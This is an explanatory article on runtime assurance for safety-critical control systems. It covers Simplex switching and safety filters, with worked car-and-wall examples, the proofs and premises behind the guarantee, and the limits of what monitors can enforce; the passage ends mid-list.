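# What runtime assurance guarantees and what it leaves unprotected

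## How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance is a way of building control systems so that a controller nobody has proved safe can still run a physical machine, called the plant. This primary controller carries out the task, such as flying a drone to its next waypoint or holding a car at cruising speed. If it was trained on data, as a neural network is, it is called a learned controller. A much simpler backup controller does little except keep the plant out of danger. At every step, a monitor checks whether the primary controller's command may pass, and if not, a safe command replaces it.

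Engineers in several fields have reinvented runtime assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists sandboxing, safety filtering and emergency braking among the many names for it. F-16 fighters began carrying one version, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in autumn 2014. In that version, the human pilot is the primary controller.

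### Why a proof in advance is hard

Hobbs and colleagues use four similar terms with distinct meanings. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, and validation assesses whether it meets its users' needs. A car that stops before every wall but not for pedestrians passes verification against the requirement "never hit a wall", but fails validation if its owner needed it to stop for both. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended. Certification determines whether a system conforms to the criteria or standards for its class.

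Engineers can verify some conventional controllers with algebra. A simple cruise control may be a single formula, and an engineer can work out what it does at every speed. A neural network consists of many numbers set by training, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "brake before the wall". Testing the network on some inputs does not prove how it will behave on the rest.

To use a tool for such proofs, an engineer supplies a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool either proves that the condition holds over the whole range, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest between these tools and still calls neural network verification "an open problem".

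Even a successful proof of this kind covers only the network. A car's safety depends on the whole loop, in which the network's command changes the car's speed and position, and these become the network's next input. A tool that analyses the loop has to enclose every state the car might reach in a shape it can compute with. That shape can also include states the car can't reach, and this excess can grow over time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on twelve standard problems, each with between two and twelve state variables and at most fifty time steps. All twelve are small next to the problem of analysing a car that steers by camera. The requirements hold in eight of them. The best tool, which was the researchers' own, certified six of those eight, and no tool certified the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre.

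*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable physical environments and black-box components among the challenges in verifying autonomous systems. A controller that keeps learning in use is even harder to verify, because it changes after it has been verified.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with experiments on two drone controllers. The first, an off-the-shelf controller optimised for speed, had to visit four points repeatedly, and during fast manoeuvres the drone overshot and hit obstacles. The second, built from data, had to fly a figure of eight. It followed the loop closely on some runs and strayed dangerously on others. Both controllers were usable for most of the mission, so discarding them would waste a lot of good flying, but relying on them alone would eventually lead to the loss of a drone.

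Runtime assurance leaves the primary controller unproven and puts the verification effort into the monitor and the backup, which are easier to verify because they have no performance goals to meet. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller supplies the skilled behaviour but has authority over the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. Hobbs and colleagues add that a more complex primary controller does not make the safety verification harder, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change that controller.

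The backup has to work by a different and simpler method than the learned controller. Running several copies of the learned controller and taking a majority vote would not do the backup's job, because the copies can share a design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes this weakness as common in learned components.

### A car and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues explain the central definitions with a car that drives straight at a wall. The car's state consists of its distance to the wall, *d*, and its speed, *v*. In the plant model, which is the mathematical description of the plant, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v* changes at the acceleration the controller commands. The hardest possible braking is *a*.

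The only safety rule is that the car must not hit the wall. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, so here it contains every state with *d* ≥ 0, at any speed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set.

That car is also beyond help, which is why a second set is necessary. The safe set contains only those states of the constraint set from which some controller can keep the car within the rules for all future time. Full braking brings the car to rest after *v*/*a* seconds, during which it covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The car can avoid the wall only if this distance fits into *d*, and so the safe set is

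*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

If 50 m remain and the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at 8 m/s², the right-hand side is 800 m²/s², so the highest safe speed is 28.3 m/s, or about 102 km/h.

If the car is at the same 50 m from the wall but moving at 35 m/s, it has hit nothing and broken no rule, but its stopping distance is 76.6 m. Even if the driver immediately brakes as hard as the car allows, it hits the wall 1.8 seconds later at 20.6 m/s. No controller can prevent the collision from this state, so a monitor that first intervenes here is too late.

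A set is invariant for a given plant and controller if the system, once inside, never leaves. The car's constraint set is not invariant, as the lost state shows. The safe set is invariant under full braking because the margin 2*ad* − *v*² stays constant while the car brakes at *a*. A car that starts with a nonnegative margin therefore keeps it until it stops, and then stays put. Under a controller that holds the speed constant, the safe set is not invariant, because the car drives out of it.

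Suppose the backup controller brakes at only 4 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort. From 50 m away, it can stop the car before it hits the wall only if the speed is at most 20 m/s. The monitor must use this smaller set of safe states, so the primary controller can't use speeds between 20 and 28.3 m/s at that distance, even though the car's brakes could have handled them.

### One control cycle

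Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the car is 50 m from a wall, travelling at 25 m/s. The learned controller has failed to recognise the wall, and its proposed command would keep the car at that speed.

The monitor uses the plant model to predict that, under this command, the car will be 47.5 m from the wall a tenth of a second later, still moving at 25 m/s. It then tests whether that state is in the safe set. Here *v*² is 625 and 2*ad* is 760, so the command passes, as do the next three. When the car is 40 m from the wall, the predicted distance is 37.5 m and 2*ad* is 600, which is less than *v*². The monitor rejects the command, and the backup controller brakes at 8 m/s² instead. The car needs 39.1 m to stop from 25 m/s, so if the backup stays in control, the car stops just under a metre from the wall.

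The test has to use the safe set because machines have inertia. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) warns against a monitor that checks only whether the next state breaks a rule. In the example, such a monitor would first step in during the last 2.5 m, but the car needs 39 m to stop.

Desai and colleagues use a more cautious test. Their monitor computes every state the plant could reach within the next two periods under any possible command, and switches to the backup if any of those states lies outside the safe set. Looking two periods ahead ensures that the backup runs at least once before the plant can leave the set. If the car in the example can accelerate at 3 m/s², this test triggers at 45 m instead of 40 m. Control returns to the primary controller once the plant reaches a smaller inner region, from which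 no command could take it out of the safe set within two periods.

The car has a one-line formula for its safe set, but computing such a formula can be intractable for machines with many state variables. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the path breaks no rule and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. Auto GCAS uses a similar method. It projects the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

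How late the monitor should act depends partly on what pilots will tolerate. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers of Auto GCAS used the pilots' ratings to decide that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

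### Switching and filtering

The classical form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which sends the plant either the primary controller's unaltered command or the backup controller's. Engineers verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic before the system goes into service, without needing to know how the primary controller works internally. A latched design leaves the backup in charge until a separate condition holds, such as the aircraft being clear of the terrain. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the monitor's test passes again. Near the boundary of the safe set, the output may switch back and forth between the two controllers, an effect called chatter. In a car, this would mean full brakes on and off several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues mention that chatter can wear actuators and make passengers unhappy.

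Mehmood and colleagues propose a variant of Simplex that does not require verifying the backup controller beforehand. Their backup produces a sequence of commands, starting with the one the primary controller has just proposed. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it keeps the plant safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the plant follows the last accepted sequence. They tested this on fifteen simulated F-16s crossing a circle under the control of neural networks. Two aircraft collided without the check, while all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

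The other main form, the safety filter, changes the command as little as safety requires. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes such filters as independent of the control policy, just as a Simplex monitor is. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands that satisfy a safety condition, the one closest to the primary controller's. The condition limits how fast the margin to the boundary may shrink. For the car the margin is 2*ad* − *v*², and a common choice is to let it shrink by no more than *k* times its present size per second. Under the plant model, this limits the acceleration to at most *k*(2*ad* − *v*²)/(2*v*) − *a*. If *k* = 2 and the primary controller again proposes to hold the car's speed at 25 m/s, the filter brakes gently at 50 m, at 1 m/s². If the car were still doing 25 m/s at 45 m, the filter would brake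 at 4.2 m/s², and on the boundary itself it would brake at the full 8 m/s². The filter thus starts braking earlier than the switch did and increases the braking gradually.

Researchers disagree about which form chatters. Hobbs and colleagues hold that the filter's smooth output removes chatter but requires more computation and more complicated mathematics. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute chattering to the filters. They see the weakness of Simplex as the size of the region from which engineers can certify that the backup recovers, since a small region gives the primary controller little room. For the car, the formula supports Hobbs and colleagues, because the braking rises steadily as the margin shrinks. But a real filter runs in discrete steps on noisy measurements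 and might still jitter, which could explain the disagreement. A designer can also combine the two forms, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, with a filter for small corrections and a switch to the backup for more serious problems.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, or when engineers can exhaustively verify the primary controller. The monitor and the backup are extra components that can fail, add to the testing required for certification, and give an attacker more targets.

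## What the guarantee says and what it assumes

The guarantee behind runtime assurance is a theorem that if the plant starts inside the safe set and certain premises hold, it never leaves that set, whatever commands the primary controller sends. No state in the safe set breaks a safety rule, so the plant never breaks one.

The proof takes only a few lines if time runs in steps and a switch takes effect immediately. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives it for a monitor that passes a command only if the next state lies in a set that the plant never leaves under the backup controller. Suppose the plant is in this set now. If the monitor passes the primary controller's command, the next state is in the set because the monitor checked that it would be. If the backup acts instead, the next state is in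 the set because the backup keeps the plant there. The same argument applies at every later step, so the plant never leaves the set.

### The theorem with timing

A real monitor runs at intervals, and the plant keeps moving between runs. Desai and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a "well-formed" design, meaning one that meets four conditions. Δ is the time between consecutive runs of the monitor, and the inner region is the part of the safe set where the primary controller may take over again.

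- Both controllers run at least once every Δ and send their commands through the same outputs.
- Under the backup controller, a plant that starts anywhere in the safe set stays in it forever.
- From the inner region, no commands of any kind can take the plant out of the safe set within 2Δ.
- From anywhere in the safe set, the backup eventually brings the plant into the inner region and keeps it there for at least Δ.

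The last condition ensures that the primary controller gets its turn again. The safety proof does not use it.

The theorem concerns the following statement, in which *s* is the current state, *S* is the safe set, and Reach(*s*, Δ) contains every state the plant could reach from *s* within Δ under any commands:

(the backup is in control and *s* ∈ *S*) or (the primary controller is in control and Reach(*s*, Δ) ⊆ *S*).

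If this statement is true at the start, it stays true forever. We can prove this by assuming the statement is true when the monitor runs and checking that it is still true after each action the monitor can take.

- It leaves the backup in control. The plant stays in the safe set, because the backup never takes it out.
- It leaves the primary controller in control. It does so only after finding that no commands could take the plant out of the safe set within 2Δ. At any moment before its next run, at least Δ of that time remains, so the statement stays true.
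- It hands control from the backup to the primary controller. This happens only in the inner region, where the plant is also at least 2Δ from any exit, so the statement stays true for the same reason.
- It hands control from the primary controller to the backup. The statement was true up to this moment, so no commands can take the plant out within Δ. The backup runs at least once in that time, and from then on it keeps the plant inside.

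The statement is therefore still true when the monitor next runs, and the argument starts again.

This proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so the controller could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as valid for all time and "regardless of the chosen primary controller". But Desai and colleagues add that the designer must know the full range of commands the controller can send, because the monitor computes the worst outcome that any of them could cause.

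This generality makes the monitor more cautious than it would otherwise need to be. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a toy plant that has a safe starting state, a second state and a crash. The backup would crash from the second state, but the primary controller would return the plant to the start, so this controller would never crash if left alone. The monitor can't rely on that, so it never lets the plant enter the second state, and the primary controller never gets to act. Desai and colleagues note that a designer could limit the worst case to what the primary controller actually does, but that the controller would then no longer be a black box.

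Several such designs can run on one machine. Desai and colleagues built a drone with one for planning a path, one for flying that path and one for the battery. They prove that each keeps its guarantee as long as no two share an output.

### The car with a monitor that runs ten times a second

If a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is 50 m from a wall, its highest safe speed is 28.3 m/s. A monitor that acts only when the car reaches that speed may act too late, because the car can speed up between checks.

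Suppose the primary controller can accelerate at up to *A* = 3 m/s² and the monitor runs every Δ = 0.1 s. In the worst case the car accelerates at *A* until the next run. By then its speed is *v* + *A*Δ, and it has used up *v*Δ + ½*A*Δ² of the distance. It is still in the safe set if

(*v* + *A*Δ)² ≤ 2*a*(*d* − *v*Δ − ½*A*Δ²).

With the numbers filled in, the condition is (*v* + 0.3)² ≤ 16(49.985 − 0.1*v*), which holds up to 27.2 m/s. Above that speed, the monitor has to switch to the backup immediately. Desai and colleagues use a more cautious test that looks two periods ahead, which lowers the limit to 26.1 m/s. A monitor that ran only once a second would have to switch above 18.8 m/s, even if it looked only one period ahead.

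Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, derives the same kind of condition in a logic for machines that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A car may accelerate only if, after accelerating for one full reaction time, it could still brake before the stopping point. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) applies this logic to a driving controller. The controller compares the distance ahead with the minimal safe distance for one execution cycle. In a simulated run, the safety controller passed on the requested acceleration for 4.15 seconds and then braked at 5 m/s².

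### Six premises

The proof uses six premises, and each of them can fail in the car.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it | How it could fail in the car |
|---|---|---|
| The safe set is truly invariant under the backup | Whenever the backup is in control | The set includes speeds at which the backup can't stop in time |
| The plant model is correct | In computing which states the plant can reach | The road is wet and the brakes deliver less than 8 m/s² |
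| The monitor knows the state | Every test starts from the current state | The sensor reports 50 m when 45 m remain |
| The monitor and the backup run on time | The backup must run within Δ of the switch | Another program holds up the processor |
| No command goes round the monitor | Only the controller in charge may move the plant | A second program also works the throttle |
| The plant starts inside the safe set | The first step of the induction | Someone turns the system on at 35 m/s |

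The invariance premise is easy to get wrong, because a set can look safe without being invariant. For the car, a monitor that checks only whether the next state breaks a rule acts too late. Miller and colleagues show that simulating further ahead does not solve this problem in general, because an unavoidable crash can always lie beyond the monitor's horizon. They also tested such monitors on simulated vehicles following a leader and report that scenarios with safety violations were common.

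The drone's battery monitor shows how a specification can name the wrong safe set. Desai and colleagues define the battery's safe set as every charge above zero, with a planner that lands the drone as the backup. Taken literally, this set is not invariant, because a drone high above the ground with 1% charge left can't land before the battery is empty. The monitor protects the drone by applying a stricter test. It subtracts the most charge that any commands could use within 2Δ and triggers a landing if the remainder would not cover a descent from the drone's maximum height.

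Auto GCAS, the collision avoidance system on the F-16, has deliberate gaps in its coverage. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Pilots can therefore turn it off, and it does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The last exception is there because, as Hobbs and colleagues mention, a navigation fault could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These exceptions are sensible, but the theorem does not protect the pilot while one applies.

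In simulations by Desai and colleagues, the remaining crashes happened because the backup ran too late after the monitor had switched to it.

A wrong premise can make the proof easier. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives an example of a model that assumes the obstacle is at least one full braking distance ahead. The model imposes this assumption in every control cycle, not only at the start, where it would be the ordinary premise that the car starts inside the safe set. It therefore discards every run in which the controller has driven too close. If the car is 50 m from the wall at 28 m/s and a faulty controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for one second, the car then has 20.5 m left and needs 60 m to stop. The model keeps only those runs in which the obstacle is at least 60 m away, as if the wall had jumped back by about 40 m. An engineer could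 therefore "prove" this controller safe without any error in the logic.

### From the model to the real machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write down the link between a theorem about a model and a claim about a machine:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*).

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, *m* is the model, *x* is the material used in design, such as training data or calibration logs, and *Ĝ* is the guarantee proved for them. On the right, *w* is the real machine, *e* is the environment it runs in, and *G* is the corresponding claim about them. *A* stands for the assumptions, and *u* stands for *m*, *x*, *w* and *e* together, because an assumption compares the model with the world. For the car, *Ĝ* is "the modelled car never hits the wall", *G* is "this car on this road never hits the wall", and *A* includes "these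 brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² on this road".

If an assumption fails, the real car may still stop in time, perhaps because it was travelling slowly, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect this.

Li and colleagues surveyed which assumptions researchers write down. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, many of which they gave more than one label. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as how the model simplifies the plant and how faithful it is. External constraints, such as the behaviour of other road users, made up 19.0%, and physical matters, such as actuator limits, timing and the starting state, made up 18.7%. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%.

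Researchers in this sample thus wrote most about the model and least about whether the controller knows the state of the plant. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind feasibility or performance guarantees, which is surprising because a missed obstacle can defeat any safety guarantee. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They cite as an exception a safety proof that holds only if no more than a stated number of measurements are missing from any window of a given number of measurements. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only for a declared region of starting states, so a user who starts the machine outside that region has no guarantee.

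The percentages are rough. Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions by hand, and they warn that their broad label for abstractions may include some assumptions about sensing. Researchers may also have considered assumptions that they left out of their papers because of page limits. The survey therefore measures what researchers publish, and engineers may document more assumptions for systems in service.

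### When nobody has verified the backup

In Black-Box Simplex, the variant by Mehmood and colleagues with an unverified backup, safety depends on the plan that the monitor has stored. A plan is a finite list of commands, the last of which repeats forever. Mehmood and colleagues call a plan permanently safe from a given state if a plant following it from that state never breaks a rule under any disturbance the model allows.

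Besides the model, their theorem assumes that the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans and already has one when the system starts. In their simulation of fifteen F-16s, the first plan was to fly in clockwise circles forever. The proof is again by induction. At each step the plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the state that follows. The monitor replaces this plan only with another permanently safe one, so it always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers produce.

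A backup in this design may be wrong, crash or enter an infinite loop. If the monitor runs out of time while checking a new plan, the plant continues with the old one. This relaxes the timing premise, since only the stored commands have to arrive on time.

However, the design relies more heavily on the plant model, because a stored plan runs without correction, while an ordinary backup controller measures the state again at every step and can correct small errors. When Mehmood and colleagues simulated seven robots with a small uncertainty in each one's position and velocity, the range of places where each robot might be grew with every step of the plan. The monitor has to verify that the plan is safe for this entire range, which took about two milliseconds for the robots. For aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues used a model without disturbances and simulated only one path per aircraft.

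Every plan also needs invariance at its end, because the last command has to be safe forever. A car can end its plan at a standstill, and the robots end theirs on straight paths that never cross. For the F-16s, the monitor requires that each aircraft has been nearly level and that every pair has been moving apart for several seconds. If they all fly straight from there, they can't collide.

Miller and colleagues list Black-Box Simplex as safe only if the safe states also form a set from which the backup can always recover. Mehmood and colleagues' theorem does not require this condition, because their definition of a permanently safe plan already covers all future time. The condition is required if the monitor simulates a plan for only a limited time and accepts it because nothing has gone wrong by then.

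Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that safety alone is a weak achievement here, because a monitor that rejects every new plan is also safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the primary controller keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave the plant in a state from which a permanently safe plan exists, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept it. A poor backup can therefore keep the primary controller from doing its job, even though it can't cause a crash.

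### When the certificate is a neural network

For many machines nobody can write down a formula for the safe set, so some researchers train a neural network instead, called a neural certificate. It assigns a number *B* to every state and proves safety if three conditions hold: *B* is at least zero in every starting state, it is negative in every unsafe state, and wherever it is at least zero, it falls slowly enough that it never drops below zero. The car's margin, 2*ad* − *v*², is a function of this kind derived by hand. With a trained network, someone has to verify that the conditions hold everywhere, and until then the invariance premise is only a conjecture.

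Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested an existing verification tool on certificates for a satellite that approaches another in orbit. The tool took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and about four minutes for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of sixteen neurons, it had produced no result after two hours.

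Henzinger and colleagues instead check the certificate during operation, and only for states the satellite could soon reach. At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a fixed horizon, given its thrust limits. If this region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the reachable part of the boundary. They prove that a positive verdict means the certificate holds until the end of the horizon, provided that the region contains every reachable state and each check finishes before the next observation. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, compared with the satellite's control interval of 100 milliseconds.

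This replaces "forever" with a fixed number of seconds. That can be enough if the backup can make the plant permanently safe within the horizon. Henzinger and colleagues give the time needed to stop a vehicle as an example of a suitable horizon, which would be 3.5 seconds for the car at 28 m/s. The guarantee still depends on the backup working and on the plant model the monitor uses to predict.

The number of faults the monitor finds depends strongly on its horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. Henzinger and colleagues took a certificate that the verification tool had already found faulty and ran it from 323 random starting states. The monitor raised a warning in 5 of the runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate can therefore be harmless over large parts of the state space. Near the boundary of the certified region, the monitor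 has more to check, and a warning may come too late for the backup.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a certificate against the plant's observed behaviour, without a plant model. It considers plants with random disturbances, for which the certificate must meet different conditions. *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the plant stays in the safe set forever with a probability of at least 1 minus the starting value of *B*. For example, a starting value of 0.01 gives a probability of at least 99%.

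Their monitor keeps a score that measures the evidence that *B* rises on average. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1 + *λδ*, where *δ* is the latest change in *B* and *λ* is a weight chosen before that change is known. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and an alarm set to go off at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm during a run, no matter how often the monitor checks the score.

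The guarantee sets no corresponding limit on how late a justified alarm may come. Suppose *B* starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 at every step, and the stake is always 4. The score then grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and passes 20 at the seventeenth step, when *B* is 0.95 and the plant is still in the safe set. If *B* rises by 0.1 per step instead, the alarm comes at the ninth step, when *B* has reached 1 and the plant may already be outside. Cao and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as evidence against the certificate and do not claim that it predicts an unsafe state. They also tested the method on a learned robot controller that acts on camera images and language instructions. Together with a predefined intervention, the monitors reduced the number of unsafe runs, adding 0.43 milliseconds per step.

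## Which requirements a monitor can enforce

The theorem behind runtime assurance covers only requirements that the plant never leave a certain set of states. People may also want an aircraft to reach the runway, preferably within ten minutes, or an automated airport gate to treat similar passengers alike when selecting them for extra screening. Whether a monitor can enforce such a requirement depends on what it can detect from the record of a run while there is still time to act, and on how it can intervene.

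### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the formal definitions. It represents a run as an infinite sequence of states, called a trace. If a run ends, its last state repeats forever in the trace. A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement, and a system has the property if all its possible traces are in that set.

A property *P* is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it:

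if *σ* ∉ *P*, then *σ* has a finite beginning *α* such that *αβ* ∉ *P* for every continuation *β*.

*P* is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite beginning *α* there is a continuation *β* such that *αβ* ∈ *P*.

"Never come within 30 m of another aircraft" is a safety property, because a single moment at 29 m violates it. "Reach the runway" is a liveness property, because an aircraft that has circled for six hours may still land. The definition allows any continuation, including physically impossible ones, so even an aircraft that has run out of fuel over the ocean has not yet violated the requirement. "Reach the runway within ten minutes" is a safety property, because an eleven-minute record without a landing proves a violation.

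| Requirement | Class | Can a finite record prove a violation? | Can a finite record prove fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never come within 30 m | Safety | Yes | No |
| Reach the runway | Liveness | No | Yes |
| Reach it within ten minutes | Safety | Yes | Yes |
| Treat two passengers alike | Compares runs, if each passenger is a separate run | Only if it covers both passengers | No |

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Reach the runway without ever coming within 30 m of another aircraft" is neither a safety nor a liveness property, but it is the intersection of one of each. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property can be split in this way. Their proof uses topology, but there is a short elementary one. For a property *P*, let *S* contain every trace whose finite beginnings can all be extended to traces in *P*. This is the smallest safety property that contains *P*.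 Let *L* contain every trace except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. A trace is then in both *S* and *L* exactly when it is in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a trace in *L*. If some extension is in *P*, it is also in *L*. If none is, every extension is outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

The two parts need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, an engineer shows that some condition stays true at every step, as in the proof for the safe set. To prove a liveness property, the engineer needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of whole kilometres left to the runway. Liveness properties can also conflict. For example, "eventually stay on the ground forever" and "eventually stay in the air forever" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both.

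Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). The first three requirements in the table become G(distance ≥ 30 m), F(on runway) and F[0, 10 min](on runway). Software can turn such a formula into a monitor. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use monitors with three verdicts: "true" if every continuation meets the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For F(on runway), the verdict can never be "false", so such a monitor would never give a reason to intervene.

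### A monitor that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when its next step would break the rules. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. Schneider derives three conditions for enforceability from how such a monitor works.

- It watches a single run, so the requirement has to judge each run on its own.
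- It can't see the future. If the run would break the requirement by ending now, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step might have repaired the fault, because the program may never take that step.
- It can only reject a run after finitely many steps, so every violation has to show by then.

Any requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the system therefore cannot enforce any other kind of requirement. Schneider illustrates the limit with an online seller. A monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except serve that customer. But a seller who takes the money and then stops altogether also complies, so the monitor cannot enforce the rule that every paying customer gets served.

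Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is the rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so halting cannot prevent a violation. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no steps.

Schneider saw no obstacle to using these monitors in safety-critical systems, but halting the controller of a physical plant is rarely safe. A car, for example, keeps rolling after its software stops. Runtime assurance therefore hands control to the backup. A monitor that only reads the record could switch too late, so Abate and colleagues test the combined state of the plant and the monitor, and require a known sequence of commands that leads back to a state where the backup is certain to work.

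### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor with more powers can enforce more than safety properties. Schneider had already considered monitors that replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and concluded that this makes no material difference. The paper's monitor, an edit automaton, can also suppress an action, remember it and insert it later. Its output must always meet the requirement, and it must leave compliant runs unchanged.

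A rule might require any program that takes an action to eventually write an entry in an audit log. A halting monitor can't enforce this liveness property, because the program violates the rule from its first action until it writes the entry, which it may never do. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back each action while making it appear to the program that the action has taken effect. Once the program writes the audit entry, the monitor releases everything it has held back. If the program never writes the entry, none of its actions take effect, and a run with no actions complies with the rule. Databases use the same method when they make all the changes in a transaction visible together.

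Ligatti and colleagues prove that the method works for what they call renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. In a compliant run, the monitor therefore always reaches another point where it may release what it holds. The theorem also requires that the empty run complies and that a computer can decide whether any given finite run does. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some mixtures of the two.

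The rule "close every file you open" is not a renewal property if the program uses two files. The program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, reopen it, close file 2, reopen it, and so on forever. Each opening is eventually followed by a closing, so the infinite run complies, but at least one file is always open after the start, so the monitor is never allowed to release anything. With a single file the rule is a renewal property, because every closing completes a transaction.

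Even where this method succeeds, the monitor only hides the program's behaviour until the program does the good thing itself. This is possible only if nobody outside needs to see the behaviour earlier. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program then waits for the reply, and an action may have a different effect if it comes late. A monitor also can't insert some actions, for example because it lacks a secret key.

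In a physical plant, nearly every command is like the email. If a monitor holds back a turn until it determines whether the aircraft will land, the aircraft flies straight on in the meantime, and the learned controller's sensor readings show that the turn did not happen. The monitor also can't leave the aircraft without a command, because the aircraft keeps moving whatever the monitor does.

Inserting actions is also harder. A monitor could write an audit entry itself because that is a single action, but reaching a runway takes thousands of commands that depend on the wind and the aircraft's position. A monitor that could insert all of them would be an autopilot. Abate and colleagues restrict their design to safety properties for this reason, writing that enforcing liveness "appears to be essentially equivalent to solving the controller synthesis problem". Solving that problem means constructing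 a controller that provably does the task, which runtime assurance is supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) accept this drawback and solve the problem in advance for systems with finitely many states. Their method uses a map of which states can follow which to compute the moves a controller must keep making to reach its goals. During operation, it determines which of these moves are due, based on the run so far, and makes the learned controller more likely to choose them. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly it does so. A robot could follow its learned behaviour most of the time but head urgently for the charging station when its battery is low.

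Anand and colleagues proved the method sound and tested it on a simulated robot that collects rewards on a grid and must keep returning to certain cells. The mechanism requires a map of the transitions but not their probabilities. An aircraft has no finite map unless engineers construct a simplified one, and Anand and colleagues leave the use of such simplifications to future work.

### Events a monitor can't prevent

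Schneider's result leaves open which safety properties a halting monitor can enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, answer this by dividing events into those that the monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules for a computer system:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
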